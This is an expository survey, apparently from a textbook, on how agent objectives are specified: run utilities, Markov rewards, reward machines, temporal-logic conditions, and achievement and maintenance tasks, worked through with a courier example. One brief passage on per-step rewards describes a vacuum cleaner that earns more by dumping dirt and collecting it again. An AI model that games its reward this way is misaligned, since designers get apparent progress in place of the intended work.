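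A short formula can still be hard to optimise. An agent that maximises a sum of state scores can ignore the points it has already collected. With an arbitrary run utility, anything in the past may change which action is best now, as at the second shop. A planner may therefore have to treat every history as a separate case. Subramani and colleagues call arbitrary functions on runs "generally intractable to optimise", but leave a careful study of the trade-off between expressive power and tractability to future work.

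## When can a score on whole runs be replaced by a reward at each step?

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually give the agent a Markov reward after each step rather than scoring whole runs. A Markov reward is a number that depends only on the state before the step, the action the agent took and the state after it.

In 2004, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal, the reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if this is true, and intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

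Rewards on transitions can express more than scores on states. For example, a Markov reward can reproduce the courier's run scores, which no sum of state scores could. It gives 10 for moving from the dock or the corridor to delivered, 4 for moving from the spill to delivered, and 0 for every other transition.

### Paying for each change in the score

Bowling and colleagues describe an easy way to turn any run utility into a stream of rewards. Let h be the run so far, and h·t the same run with the transition t added. For each transition, the designer pays the change it makes to the score:

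r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

This requires a score for unfinished runs as well as finished ones. Over three transitions, which take the run from h₀ to h₃, the payments add up to

[u(h₁) − u(h₀)] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + [u(h₃) − u(h₂)] = u(h₃) − u(h₀)

The scores in between cancel. The starting score is the same for every run, so the total payment ranks runs exactly as u does.

The reward for a step has to be negative when the score falls. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of a runner who wants to beat the previous day's time but doesn't mind getting slower. The runner's best plan is then to improve, fall back and improve again, repeatedly. The vacuum cleaner that dumped its dirt back on the floor could likewise earn more reward by collecting it again, because it lost none for dumping it.

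However, these rewards can depend on the whole history. In Tileworld, where the score is the fraction of holes filled, filling a hole gives a reward of 1/4 if four holes have appeared so far and 1/10 if ten have, even though the grid may look the same in both cases. Bowling and colleagues note that the agent generally can't work out such a reward from its latest observation, and that an outside observer may need a complete memory of the run to do so. The reduction makes the reward hypothesis true in a trivial sense, because the rewards are just the run utility divided among the steps.

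### Five conditions for a Markov reward

Bowling and colleagues suppose that a designer compares gambles over finite runs, and ask which preferences a Markov reward can match. Their first four conditions are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which guarantee that a run utility exists. Completeness requires the designer to prefer one of any two gambles or find them equally good. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence, as before, means that mixing in a common third gamble doesn't change the order. Continuity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The earlier method for scoring a delivery after a spill relied on continuity.

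The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is new. Each transition t must have a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for every two gambles A and B, the designer is indifferent between these two lotteries:

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B alone with probability γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A alone with probability γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))

If γ(t) is 1, all the probabilities are one half. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a traveller has a good afternoon or a dull one, and the traveller can add an hour's wait to either. The axiom requires the traveller to be indifferent between the two choices. If the good afternoon is worth 10, the dull one 0 and the wait −1, adding the wait to the good afternoon gives an average of (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5, and adding it to the dull one gives (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5.

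More generally, the axiom means that putting t in front of two gambles multiplies the difference in their values by γ(t). The difference can shrink or vanish, but it can't change sign. The shopper who needs both bread and milk violates the axiom, because the first purchase reverses which item is better at the second shop.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some utility u represents them and has the form

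u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where t·h is the run h with t put in front, and the empty run scores 0. The value of a run is the reward for its first transition plus the discounted value of the rest. They also give an efficient algorithm that builds the reward and the discount from preferences of this kind.

The discount in this theorem can vary from one transition to another. For example, if a spill reduces the value of a later delivery from 10 to 4, the transition into the spill has a discount of 0.4, however many moves the delivery then takes. Most reinforcement learning uses one fixed discount, and Subramani and colleagues point out that the theorem does not guarantee a reward that works with a fixed discount.

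People can argue that a rational designer must obey the other four axioms, such as independence and transitivity, but it isn't irrational to break the fifth by wanting both bread and milk. The shopper breaks it only because the description of the second shop leaves out what is in the bag. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by letting the designer, who may observe more than the agent, supply the reward.

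### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had earlier studied the hypothesis by asking which behaviours a Markov reward can express. They imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a Markov reward. Alice can define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies from better to worse, or a partial ordering of runs of a fixed length. The policies are deterministic and reactive. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all earn the highest expected total from the starting state and every other policy earns less. In a looser version, the acceptable policies can earn different amounts as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one.

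"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that, for each kind of task it considers, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, which makes four policies acceptable. A smaller example has two states and two actions, left and right, and the agent must pick a different action in each state. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, then left and right are both optimal in each state. A policy that picks left in both states is therefore optimal too, although the task forbids it. A run utility can express this task because it can check whether the two actions in the run were different.

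The theorem shows only that such cases exist. Abel and Ho informally restate it as true of every finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with one state and two actions, a Markov reward can express every possible task of this kind, since the only tasks are to favour one action, favour the other, or treat them equally.

The result also depends on what it means to express a task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that if a task is a single deterministic reactive policy, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. For instance, the designer could give a reward of 1 for the prescribed action in each state and 0 for any other. This reward simply encodes the policy, so the designer would have to know the right actions already. Skalse and Abate prefer a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies correctly. Training in complex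 environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

Abel and colleagues provide algorithms that find a Markov reward for a given task in a given environment, or determine that none exists. The algorithm for acceptable policies uses the fact that a policy's expected total is linear in the rewards, with each reward weighted by how often the policy is expected to collect it and later visits discounted. The algorithm computes these discounted visit counts for every acceptable policy and for every neighbour, meaning a policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. It then uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to look for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same total and maximise their margin over the neighbours. If the largest possible margin is not positive, no suitable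 reward exists.

The procedure takes polynomial time, partly because it doesn't have to compare all policies. With ten states and three actions there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies, but each has only 20 neighbours, which are the policies that choose a different action in exactly one state. If the rewards can take only finitely many values, rather than any real value, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

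Abel and colleagues also tested how often tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them. For each setting, they drew 200 random tasks, each a set of acceptable policies, in a small environment that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no such reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the environments were tiny and the tasks random, we can't infer much from these results about how often real tasks would lack a Markov reward.

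Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Alice may therefore need to know which environment Bob will operate in before she can choose the rewards.

### Where run utilities stand among seventeen forms

Markov rewards and run utilities are only two forms of objective. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 forms by the orderings of policies that each can produce. One form covers another if, in every environment, it can produce every ordering that the other can. They determine whether the first form covers the second for all 289 ordered pairs, and show the results in a diagram with the more expressive forms higher up.

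Run utilities are in the middle of the ranking by expressiveness. They can express every objective that can be written with Markov rewards, long-run average rewards, reward machines (explained below) or linear temporal logic, a formal language for pass-or-fail conditions on runs. Eight forms are strictly more expressive, including functions that assign a number to an agent's whole probability distribution over runs. Subramani and colleagues suspect that there is no efficient way to optimise the most expressive forms in general.

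Lower down, no single form covers the rest. Each of these five can produce an ordering that the other four can't:

| Form | Value of an agent | A limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average reward | average reward per step on an endless run | ignores differences confined to any finite stretch |
| Linear temporal logic | probability that the run satisfies a formula | gives each run only 0 or 1 |
| Reward machine | expected discounted reward, with a finite memory | can't jump when the agent changes slightly |
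| Function of the expected total | any function of the expected Markov reward | keeps no memory of earlier steps |
| Regularised reward | expected Markov reward minus a charge that depends on how the agent randomises | keeps no memory of earlier steps |

The limit on jumps can make a discounted reward unsuitable for a task. Suppose an agent leaves the dock with probability ε at each step, and the task is to leave eventually. On an endless run, it succeeds with probability 1 for any ε above 0, and with probability 0 if ε is 0. A formula in temporal logic can express this task. With a discounted reward, the agent's value changes smoothly as ε approaches 0, so a reward that treats all positive values of ε as equally good must treat ε = 0 as equally good too.

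The diagram covers only agents without memory. Its negative results also hold for agents with memory, but some of the positive ones don't. Several forms near the top score an agent by its expected count of each transition, with later transitions discounted. Two agents without memory that have the same counts always have the same distribution over runs, but agents with memory may not. In the shopper example, if the first shop is equally likely to have bread or milk, a shopper who always completes the list and one who always buys the same item twice have identical counts. A reward machine can score these two shoppers differently, which no function of the counts can do.

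### Reward machines

A reward machine gives the reward a small memory of its own. It consists of a finite set of memory states, one of which is the starting state, a rule that updates the memory after each transition, and a rule that sets the reward according to the transition and the change in memory. This one handles the shopping task:

| Memory | Transition | Reward | New memory |
|---|---|---|---|
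| empty bag | e₀ → e₁ (buys bread) | 0 | bread |
| empty bag | e₀ → e₂ (buys milk) | 0 | milk |
| bread | e₃ → e₅ (buys milk) | 1 | finished |
| milk | e₃ → e₄ (buys bread) | 1 | finished |
| any | any other | 0 | unchanged |

Every success earns 1 and every failure earns 0. If we treat each pair of a place and a memory state as one enlarged state, the reward is Markov again, and a reactive agent that can see the memory can complete the list every time. This is state augmentation, but the designer writes down only the memory and a computer forms the pairs. With 200 places and four memory states, the designer describes only the memory states, but the agent may have to learn about all 800 pairs. Because the memory must be finite, this method can't handle unlimited counts, such as those in Tileworld.

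The designer still has to decide what the memory should record. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, gives a criterion for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Two histories can share an enlarged state if they end in the same physical state, if the decision maker is indifferent between them whatever common plan follows, and if both conditions still hold after any further step they share. Haskell proves that, under certain axioms and regularity conditions, merging these histories gives the smallest enlargement that still lets the decision maker evaluate plans one step at a time. For the shopper, the memory would record bread and milk separately but not the route between the shops. The criterion takes the preferences as given, so it doesn't help a designer who is unsure of them.

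For some objectives, the useful thing to remember is the total reward so far. Abel and Ho cite 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on "stock augmentation", which supports goals such as keeping a total within a certain range. A Markov reward without this memory can't express such a goal in general, because whether the next unit helps or harms depends on how much the agent already has.

### What run utilities miss

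Some attitudes to risk require a run utility but nothing stronger. In an example from Skalse and Abate, a designer prefers an agent that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise, although the gamble has the higher average, 5.5. Scoring each run by the square root of its total gives the reliable agent 2.24 and the gambler 1.66, as the designer wants. But Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce such a transformation. If the discount is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs in the same order, their totals can differ only in scale and starting point. (Exceptions are possible in a particular environment where most of those runs can't happen.)

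As the threshold for clean deliveries showed, run utilities fail when the objective depends on the whole distribution of runs. Limits on probabilities can even reverse a preference. Suppose a client wants as many deliveries as possible, with at most a 10% probability of a spill. Fast spills 20% of the time, so the client prefers even Idle to Fast. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether Slow replaces the chosen courier. Fast mixed with Slow spills 10% of the time and delivers 95% of the time. Idle mixed with Slow never spills but delivers only 45% of the time, so the client now prefers the mixture with Fast. This reversal violates independence, and no run utility can produce it. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar case for constrained Markov decision processes, the standard model for such limits.

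Ranking agents by the worse of two averages causes the same problem. Suppose one agent averages 1 unit of safety and 0 of speed, and another averages 0 of safety and 1 of speed. The worse average is 0 for both. An agent that tosses a coin to choose which of them to copy averages half a unit of each, so this rule ranks it above both. Under a utility over runs, a random mixture of two equally good agents is exactly as good as each of them. Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards can express a combination of several objectives only if it amounts to a weighted sum of them.

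Another popular measure subtracts a penalty for variance from the average. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to receive either 0 or 1. If the penalty is four times the variance, always choosing 1 gives totals of 1 or 2, for a value of 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, with no variance, for a value of 1. The best agent therefore needs to remember the first reward. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to their fifth axiom and propose enlarging the state. That lets a reactive agent make the right choice here, but it doesn't turn the penalty into a run utility, because the penalty can also violate independence. A certain 1 is worth more than a certain 0, but a coin toss between totals of 0 and 1 has a value of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is less than the value of a certain 0.

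Absolute priorities violate continuity instead. A designer might want the courier to minimise the chance of a spill first, and to consider deliveries only when two agents are equally safe. A clean delivery is then better than no delivery, and no delivery is better than a spill, but no mixture of a clean delivery and a spill is exactly as good as no delivery. A mixture with any chance of a spill is worse than no delivery, and one with no chance of a spill is better. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends an older result showing that without continuity, utilities become lists of numbers compared in order of priority. It characterises the corresponding rewards for Markov decision processes and shows that the best policies keep many of the convenient properties that they have with ordinary rewards but lose in constrained processes.

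Finally, an objective can concern what the agent could have done. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal and give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state", which the agent can satisfy without ever returning. Suppose two buildings look the same, except that in one the storeroom door locks behind anyone who enters. The courier should fetch parts from the storeroom if it can get back out, and otherwise stay at the dock. The run "dock, storeroom" is identical in both buildings, so a run utility gives it the same score in both. It therefore can't rank entering above staying in one building and below it in the other.

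Modal tasks have practical uses. Skalse and Abate suggest telling a robot that trains in simulation to avoid both unsafe states and states from which it could quickly reach one. This margin would help if the simulation understates the danger. They also describe research on avoiding side effects as naturally modal, because it often concerns what an agent remains able to do.

### Are the missing tasks reasonable?

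Defenders of run utilities can reply that many of these tasks are incoherent because they violate continuity or independence. Subramani and colleagues take this reply seriously, since someone who accepts both axioms may see little benefit in more expressive ways to specify objectives.

The reply works well against the variance penalty, which can lead a designer to prefer a certain 0 to an even chance of 0 or 1, even though the gamble can't do worse and might do better. A run utility such as the square root expresses the same caution without rejecting gambles of this kind.

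This argument is less convincing against limits on probabilities. A company that runs a thousand couriers can treat the whole fleet's year as one run and score it by its spill rate, which restates the limit as a run utility. But an inspector who approves a single machine before it operates has no spill rate to score, and a rule about acceptable risk has to refer to a probability. People may also find it easier to agree publicly on a limit than on how heavily to penalize a spill.

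Absolute priorities save the designer from choosing a penalty for spills. But if every route carried even a one-in-a-billion chance of a spill, the courier would never leave the dock. A designer who finds that absurd is willing to risk a spill to make a delivery when the chance is small enough, and so accepts continuity.

Completeness is also open to doubt. Bowling and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on values such as justice and mercy, which people may be unable to compare, as opposed to finding them equally good. A run utility ranks every pair of runs, even those the designer cannot compare. Abel and Ho regard the choice of axioms for goals as an open question because researchers have explored only a few of the possibilities so far.

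None of this applies to modal tasks, because wanting to be able to return is not irrational. The reply here has to be that the designer can restate the task as a reward at each step. Skalse and Abate prove that this is possible within one known environment, where every modal task has an equivalent Markov reward. For the storeroom, the designer would list every state from which the courier can get back and penalise the others. Skalse and Abate object that this is laborious and requires detailed knowledge of the environment, whereas reinforcement learning is meant for specifying tasks in environments that nobody has mapped. Outside a known environment, the objective has to take both the environment and the run as inputs.

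## What is a pass-or-fail condition on runs, and when has an agent met it?

A pass-or-fail condition on runs, or run predicate, is a function Ψ : R → {0, 1} that gives 1 to each run that satisfies the task and 0 to each run that fails it. A designer who can't decide whether a delivery after a spill is worth 4 or 6 may still know whether it counts as doing the job. Leuştean, following Wooldridge's textbook, calls the pair (Env, Ψ) a task environment, where the environment Env determines how the world responds to the agent. Achievement and maintenance tasks are the special cases in which success depends only on whether the run visits certain states.

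A run predicate is also a run utility that uses only the numbers 0 and 1. In the formula for expected utility, each successful run then contributes its probability and each failed run contributes nothing:

EU(Ag, Env) = Σ Ψ(r) × P(r | Ag, Env) = P(Ψ | Ag, Env)

An agent's expected utility is therefore its probability of success. If the task is to deliver without spilling, Fast scores 0.8, Slow 0.9 and Idle 0.

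### Three standards of success

The predicate Ψ applies to runs, but the designer has to choose an agent, which may produce many different runs. Leuştean gives three definitions of when an agent succeeds. On the pessimistic definition, every run the agent can produce must satisfy Ψ, while on the optimistic definition at least one must. The probabilistic definition measures success by P(Ψ | Ag, Env), the probability that a run of agent Ag in environment Env satisfies Ψ, so a designer who wants a pass-or-fail verdict must also choose a minimum probability, such as 0.85.

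| Condition | Fast | Slow | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| deliver | every run (1) | some runs (0.9) | no run (0) |
| never spill | some runs (0.8) | every run (1) | every run (1) |
| deliver and never spill | some runs (0.8) | some runs (0.9) | no run (0) |

The pessimistic standard requires only a list of what can happen, without probabilities. It is useful when nobody knows the odds or when a single failure would be unacceptable. However, it rules out both an agent that always fails and one that fails once in a billion runs, and none of the three couriers meets it for a clean delivery. The optimistic standard is so lenient that Fast would meet it even if 999 of every 1,000 trips ended in a spill. It is more useful for finding faults, because a courier is certain never to spill exactly when it fails the optimistic standard for the task "spill something".

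The courier has only a few runs, each with a positive probability, so succeeding on "every run" means succeeding with probability 1, and succeeding on "some run" means succeeding with probability above 0. These equivalences can fail when runs are endless. Suppose Slow can keep trying to leave the corridor, with a 0.1 chance of staying there each time. The chance that it is still there after n attempts is 0.1ⁿ, so it eventually delivers with probability 1. But a run in which every attempt fails is still possible, so Slow doesn't meet the pessimistic standard.

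*Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues, 2026) offers another standard for tasks where no agent can guarantee success. One agent dominates another if it succeeds against every environment behaviour that the other succeeds against. It strictly dominates the other if the other doesn't also dominate it. An agent is best-effort if no other agent strictly dominates it. For a clean delivery, Fast succeeds whenever the fast route doesn't spill, and Slow succeeds whenever its second leg works. Each can succeed where the other fails, so neither dominates the other, but both strictly dominate Idle. Best effort therefore rules out waiting at the dock without using any probabilities, but it doesn't determine which of Fast and Slow to use.

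### Why a share of runs is not a probability

Choosing the agent with the largest share of successful possible runs can mislead a designer who doesn't know the runs' probabilities, because some runs may be far more likely than others.

Suppose an agent's success depends on coin tosses. If the first toss is tails, the run ends in failure. If it is heads, three more tosses follow, and the run fails only if all three are tails. There are nine possible runs, one that ends after the first toss and eight that continue. Seven of the nine succeed, or 78%, but the runs are not equally likely. The run that ends after the first toss has probability 1/2 and each of the others has probability 1/16, so the agent succeeds with probability 7/16, or about 44%.

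The gap between the share of runs that succeed and the probability of success grows with the number of tosses. With ten further tosses instead of three, 1,023 of the 1,025 possible runs succeed, yet the probability of success is still just below one half. The share also depends on how finely the designer describes the states. If, in the case with three further tosses, the designer also recorded whether it was raining when the first toss came up tails, the early failure would split into two runs. The share of successes would drop from 7 in 9 to 7 in 10, although the agent would be no less reliable.

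### A language for conditions on runs

Most tasks cover too many runs to list, so designers need a compact way to describe the successful ones. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for specifying concurrent programs, is a common choice. It treats a run as a sequence of instants, each with a set of facts that are true at that instant. A formula combines such facts using "and", "or", "not" and "if", along with operators that refer to later instants:

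| Operator | When it is true | A sentence about the courier |
|---|---|---|
| next p | there is a next instant, and p is true then | "After its next move, the courier is in the corridor." |
| eventually p | p is true now or at some later instant | "The courier delivers the load." |
| always p | p is true now and at every later instant | "The courier never spills anything." |
| p until q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every instant before that | "The load arrives, and nothing spills before it does." |

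The grammar in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) has only two basic temporal operators, next and until. "Eventually p" is shorthand for "true until p", and "always p" means that "not p" never becomes true.

"Until" requires its second condition to hold at some point. Slow's failed run ends in the corridor, so it doesn't satisfy the last sentence in the table, even though nothing spilled. A designer who would accept that run can use the weak version of "until", which is also satisfied if the first condition holds throughout the run and the second never holds.

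Some conditions, such as "report only after delivering", depend on the order of events. Suppose the courier delivers at a client's door and reports at an office. In one run it goes from the dock to the client and then to the office, and in another it goes to the office first. Both runs visit the same three places, so no list of places to reach or avoid can distinguish them. Only the first run satisfies the formula "not at the office until at the client", with the weak "until".

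The same is true of "every request is eventually answered", or in LTL, "always, if there is a request, then eventually there is an answer". The sequence "request, answer" satisfies this formula, but "request, answer, request" doesn't, although both contain the same two kinds of event. The formula also accepts two requests followed by a single answer, which the designer may not have intended.

*Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) includes actions by treating the latest action as a fact about the instant that follows it. To require that the courier go fast only on a dry floor, a designer can write "always, if the next action is fast, the floor is dry now". But no formula can express that the courier is able to go fast whenever the floor is dry, because, as the paper explains, such logics describe the runs that actually happen, not those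 that are possible. The same limit prevented a run utility from expressing the storeroom task.

### When the run ends

LTL was designed for endless runs. LTLf, the version for finite runs, uses the same formulas but interprets them only up to the last instant. According to *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023), the formal definitions differ only in that LTLf requires each position to come before the end of the run.

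This small change can give a formula a very different meaning. On an endless run, "always eventually at the dock" requires the courier to keep returning to the dock forever. On a finite run, it requires only that the courier be at the dock at the last instant, so a courier that returned a hundred times but finished at the client's door would fail. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that "eventually always at the dock" reduces to the same condition on a finite run. The rule about requests keeps its meaning because an "if" separates "always" from "eventually".

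Whether the run ends also affects when an observer can detect a failure. Any delay in returning to the dock is acceptable on an endless run, so no finite record can show that the courier has broken the rule. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) notes that a formula of this kind has only infinite counterexamples in LTL but finite ones in LTLf. Similarly, an unanswered request is still pending at any point in an endless run, but it becomes a failure if a finite run ends first. A designer who wants answers within ten steps has to write that limit into the formula.

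LTLf can't express every condition that a finite automaton can check. For example, De Giacomo and Vardi note that it can't require a run to have an even number of instants, which an automaton can check by switching between two memory states at each step. They propose an extension, LDLf, that can express every condition a finite automaton can check.

### The case for conditions

Leuştean complains that people don't think in utilities, and conditions are probably easier to write as plain sentences, such as "deliver the load and don't spill it". The advantage is probably smaller for formulas. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study from Brown University, tested researchers and learners over two years, using three written surveys and a round in which participants explained their thinking aloud. The tasks included translating English into LTL and matching formulas with particular runs, and the answers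 revealed several misconceptions. Experts can make mistakes too. For example, De Giacomo and Vardi's informal explanation of "until" swaps its two conditions, although their formal definition is correct.

A stronger advantage of conditions is that they are easy to combine. De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues give the example of a travel expense claim involving three agents. The traveller's goal is for the claim to be approved eventually, and the manager's is to approve or deny it eventually. The expense handler must eventually approve well-documented claims and eventually deny the others or return them for resubmission. A company that wants all these goals met can join them with "and", without deciding how many denied claims are as bad as one wrongful approval.

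A designer can also check whether a condition can be met before building the agent. De Giacomo and Vardi show how to write a planning problem as LTLf formulas that describe the starting situation, the effects of each action and the goal. A plan exists exactly when at least one finite run satisfies all of these formulas. If no run does, the task is impossible as described.

### What a pass mark leaves out

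*Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* (Haddawy and Hanks, 1998) examines the weaknesses of goals that an agent either achieves or doesn't. Most planning research at the time used such goals. Of 67 papers on planning algorithms from conferences in 1992, 1994 and 1996, 55 judged a plan's success only by whether the goal held at the end.

Under such a goal, a near miss counts as a complete failure, and all successes count as equal, even if one wastes fuel or takes all day. Someone who asks for three library books may still want the other two if one is on loan, but an agent whose goal is to bring all three has no reason to bring only two.

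Haddawy and Hanks report that maximising the probability of reaching a goal is guaranteed to agree with maximising expected utility only if all successes have the same utility and all failures share a single lower one. For instance, if a clean delivery is worth 10, Fast has the higher expected utility when a delivery after a spill is worth more than 5, but Slow is still the better choice under the condition "deliver without spilling", even if a delivery after a spill is worth 9.9.

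### Building a utility from goals

Haddawy and Hanks propose a compromise that keeps the goals but gives credit for partly achieving them. Each goal i has its own utility Uᵢ, and the resources used, such as time and fuel, have a utility U_R. In the simplest case, the value of a run is a weighted sum:

U = k₁U₁ + k₂U₂ + … + kₙUₙ + k_R U_R

The method requires goals to be independent, meaning that how much the agent achieves of one doesn't affect the designer's preferences about another. If a truck must be loaded and fuelled by 7 a.m., and either is useless without the other, the two goals aren't independent, so Haddawy and Hanks treat "loaded and fuelled" as a single goal. The shopper's bread and milk would need to be combined in the same way.

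A single goal can still have intermediate levels of success. In one example, the goal is to put a block on top of a red block. Doing so scores 1, putting it on a block of another colour scores 0.7, and anything else scores 0. The courier's utilities have the same form, with 1 for a clean delivery, 0.4 for a delivery after a spill and 0 for no delivery.

For deadlines, Haddawy and Hanks combine the amount achieved with the time at which the agent achieves it. Their example is an order for four tons of tomatoes, due in 240 minutes and worthless after 280. On a convenient scale, each ton delivered in the first of the final 40 minutes earns 40 points, each ton in the second earns 39, and so on down to 1. They compare two plans:

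- The first has a 50% chance of delivering one ton in each of the first two minutes and a 50% chance of delivering two tons in the first. Its expected score is 0.5 × 79 + 0.5 × 80 = 79.5.
- The second has a 60% chance of delivering two tons in the second minute and a 40% chance of delivering two tons in the first. Its expected score is 0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 80 = 78.8.

The first plan is slightly better because its tomatoes tend to arrive earlier. A pass-or-fail goal of four tons couldn't distinguish the plans, since both always deliver only two tons and fail.

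Partial credit requires judgements that the original goal didn't, and it removes any rule against trading one goal for another. Suppose avoiding spills has a weight of 0.9 and saving fuel 0.1, and each goal's utility runs from 0 to 1. The agent would then accept an increase of up to 11 percentage points in the chance of a spill (0.1/0.9) to go from the worst fuel use to the best. If the designer meant "never spill" literally, these weights are wrong for the task.

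### Turning a utility into a condition

The reverse conversion uses a threshold. The designer chooses a number c and counts a run as successful if its utility is at least c:

Ψ(r) = 1 if u(r) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

With the courier's original scores of 10, 4 and 0, only clean deliveries pass a threshold of 10, so Slow beats Fast by 0.9 to 0.8. Any delivery passes a threshold of 4, so Fast beats Slow by 1 to 0.9. The designer no longer needs exact scores but must still judge which runs are good enough, and that judgement can determine which agent is best.

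A threshold discards all differences among the runs on each side of it, which changes how the agent treats risk. Suppose one plan always scores 9, while another scores 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Their expected utilities are 9 and 1, but with a threshold of 10 the agent prefers the second plan, because the first never passes. If a plan is certain to pass, the agent has no reason to look for one that scores higher.

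Haddawy and Hanks describe a milder conversion called an aspiration level. If a warehouse needs 100 tons of tomatoes, any extra adds no value, but smaller amounts still earn credit. An agent that can't reach 100 tons therefore still has a reason to deliver 90 tons rather than 10.

Using several thresholds can recover the information that a single threshold discards. The courier's expected utility is 4 times the probability of scoring at least 4, plus 6 times the probability of scoring at least 10. This gives 4 × 1 + 6 × 0.8 = 8.8 for Fast and 4 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.9 = 9 for Slow, as before. The weights 4 and 6 are the gaps between successive scores, so the designer again has to judge how much better one kind of success is than another.

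## What are achievement and maintenance tasks, and what do they leave out?

An achievement task has a set G of goal states, and a run succeeds if it contains at least one of them. A maintenance task has a set B of bad states, and a run succeeds if it contains none of them. In linear temporal logic, these are "eventually G" and "always not B". For the courier, delivering the load is an achievement task with G = {delivered}, and avoiding spills is a maintenance task with B = {spill}.

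Avoiding a set of states means never reaching it, but achievement and maintenance tasks require different behaviour. A run passes an achievement task as soon as it reaches G and fails a maintenance task as soon as it enters B, whatever happens afterwards. Doing nothing is often enough for a maintenance task, as Idle shows, but it rarely completes an achievement task.

### Two games against the environment

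Wooldridge's textbook treats both kinds of task as games. The agent picks an action, and the environment then picks one of the states that could follow. Whatever the environment picks, the agent must reach G to win an achievement task and stay out of B to win a maintenance task. This is the pessimistic standard again, so the probabilities of those states don't matter.

If the next state depends only on the present state and the action, a short procedure finds every state from which the agent can win. For an achievement task, the procedure builds a growing set:

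1. Start with the states in G.
2. Add each state that has an action whose possible outcomes are all in the set already, and record that action.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

For the courier, the set starts as {delivered}. The first round adds the spill, because any action there leads to delivered. The second adds the dock, because going fast leads to delivered or to a spill, and both are now in the set. The corridor never joins, because its only listed action, slow, might leave the courier where it is. The number of the round in which a state joins is the most moves the agent could need from there. The dock joins in round two, so the courier can guarantee a delivery within its two moves. The recorded actions are those of Fast.

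For a maintenance task, the set shrinks instead:

1. Start with all the states outside B.
2. Remove each state in which every action has a possible outcome outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.

The courier's set starts as {dock, corridor, delivered}, and no state is removed. From the dock, slow leads to the corridor and waiting leads back to the dock. From the corridor, slow leads to delivered or back to the corridor. An agent that takes only these actions never spills, and Slow and Idle are both such agents.

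Removing one state can lead to the removal of states that come before it. Suppose the slow route led from the dock to an icy ramp, where every action might cause a spill. The first round would remove the ramp, so slow would no longer be a safe action at the dock. The dock would stay in the set because the courier could still wait there, but of the three agents only Idle would be safe. If the courier couldn't wait either, the second round would remove the dock, and no agent could be sure of avoiding a spill.

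Both procedures always stop, because every round except the last adds or removes at least one of finitely many states. They also give the agent a suitable action for each winning state, so a reactive agent is enough.

### Winning both games at once

The courier can guarantee either a delivery or no spill, but not both. At the dock, it must choose fast to guarantee the delivery, and slow or wait to guarantee no spill. To check the combined task, the designer can run the achievement procedure without ever adding a state in B. The set starts as {delivered}, and the spill state can't be added to it. No action at the dock is sure to lead into the set, so the procedure stops at once.

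A designer who wants both therefore has to accept some risk. Slow is the least risky of the three agents because it does both with probability 0.9, compared with 0.8 for Fast.

Strictly, this procedure solves "avoid B until G", which leaves the agent free to enter B after reaching G. In *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals*, Yao, Alechina and Logan give a Mars rover a goal of this form, "no hole until at (x, y)". A rover that reached (x, y) and then fell into a hole would still have achieved this goal. This freedom doesn't matter for the courier, because nothing can go wrong after a delivery. In tasks where it does matter, the designer can run the maintenance procedure first and count only the goal states that remain.

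The rover's program also handles reaching and avoiding differently. It has plans for reaching places, but Yao and colleagues explain that a condition such as "never let the battery run flat" has no plan of its own. It only restricts which other plans the agent may choose and how the agent carries them out.

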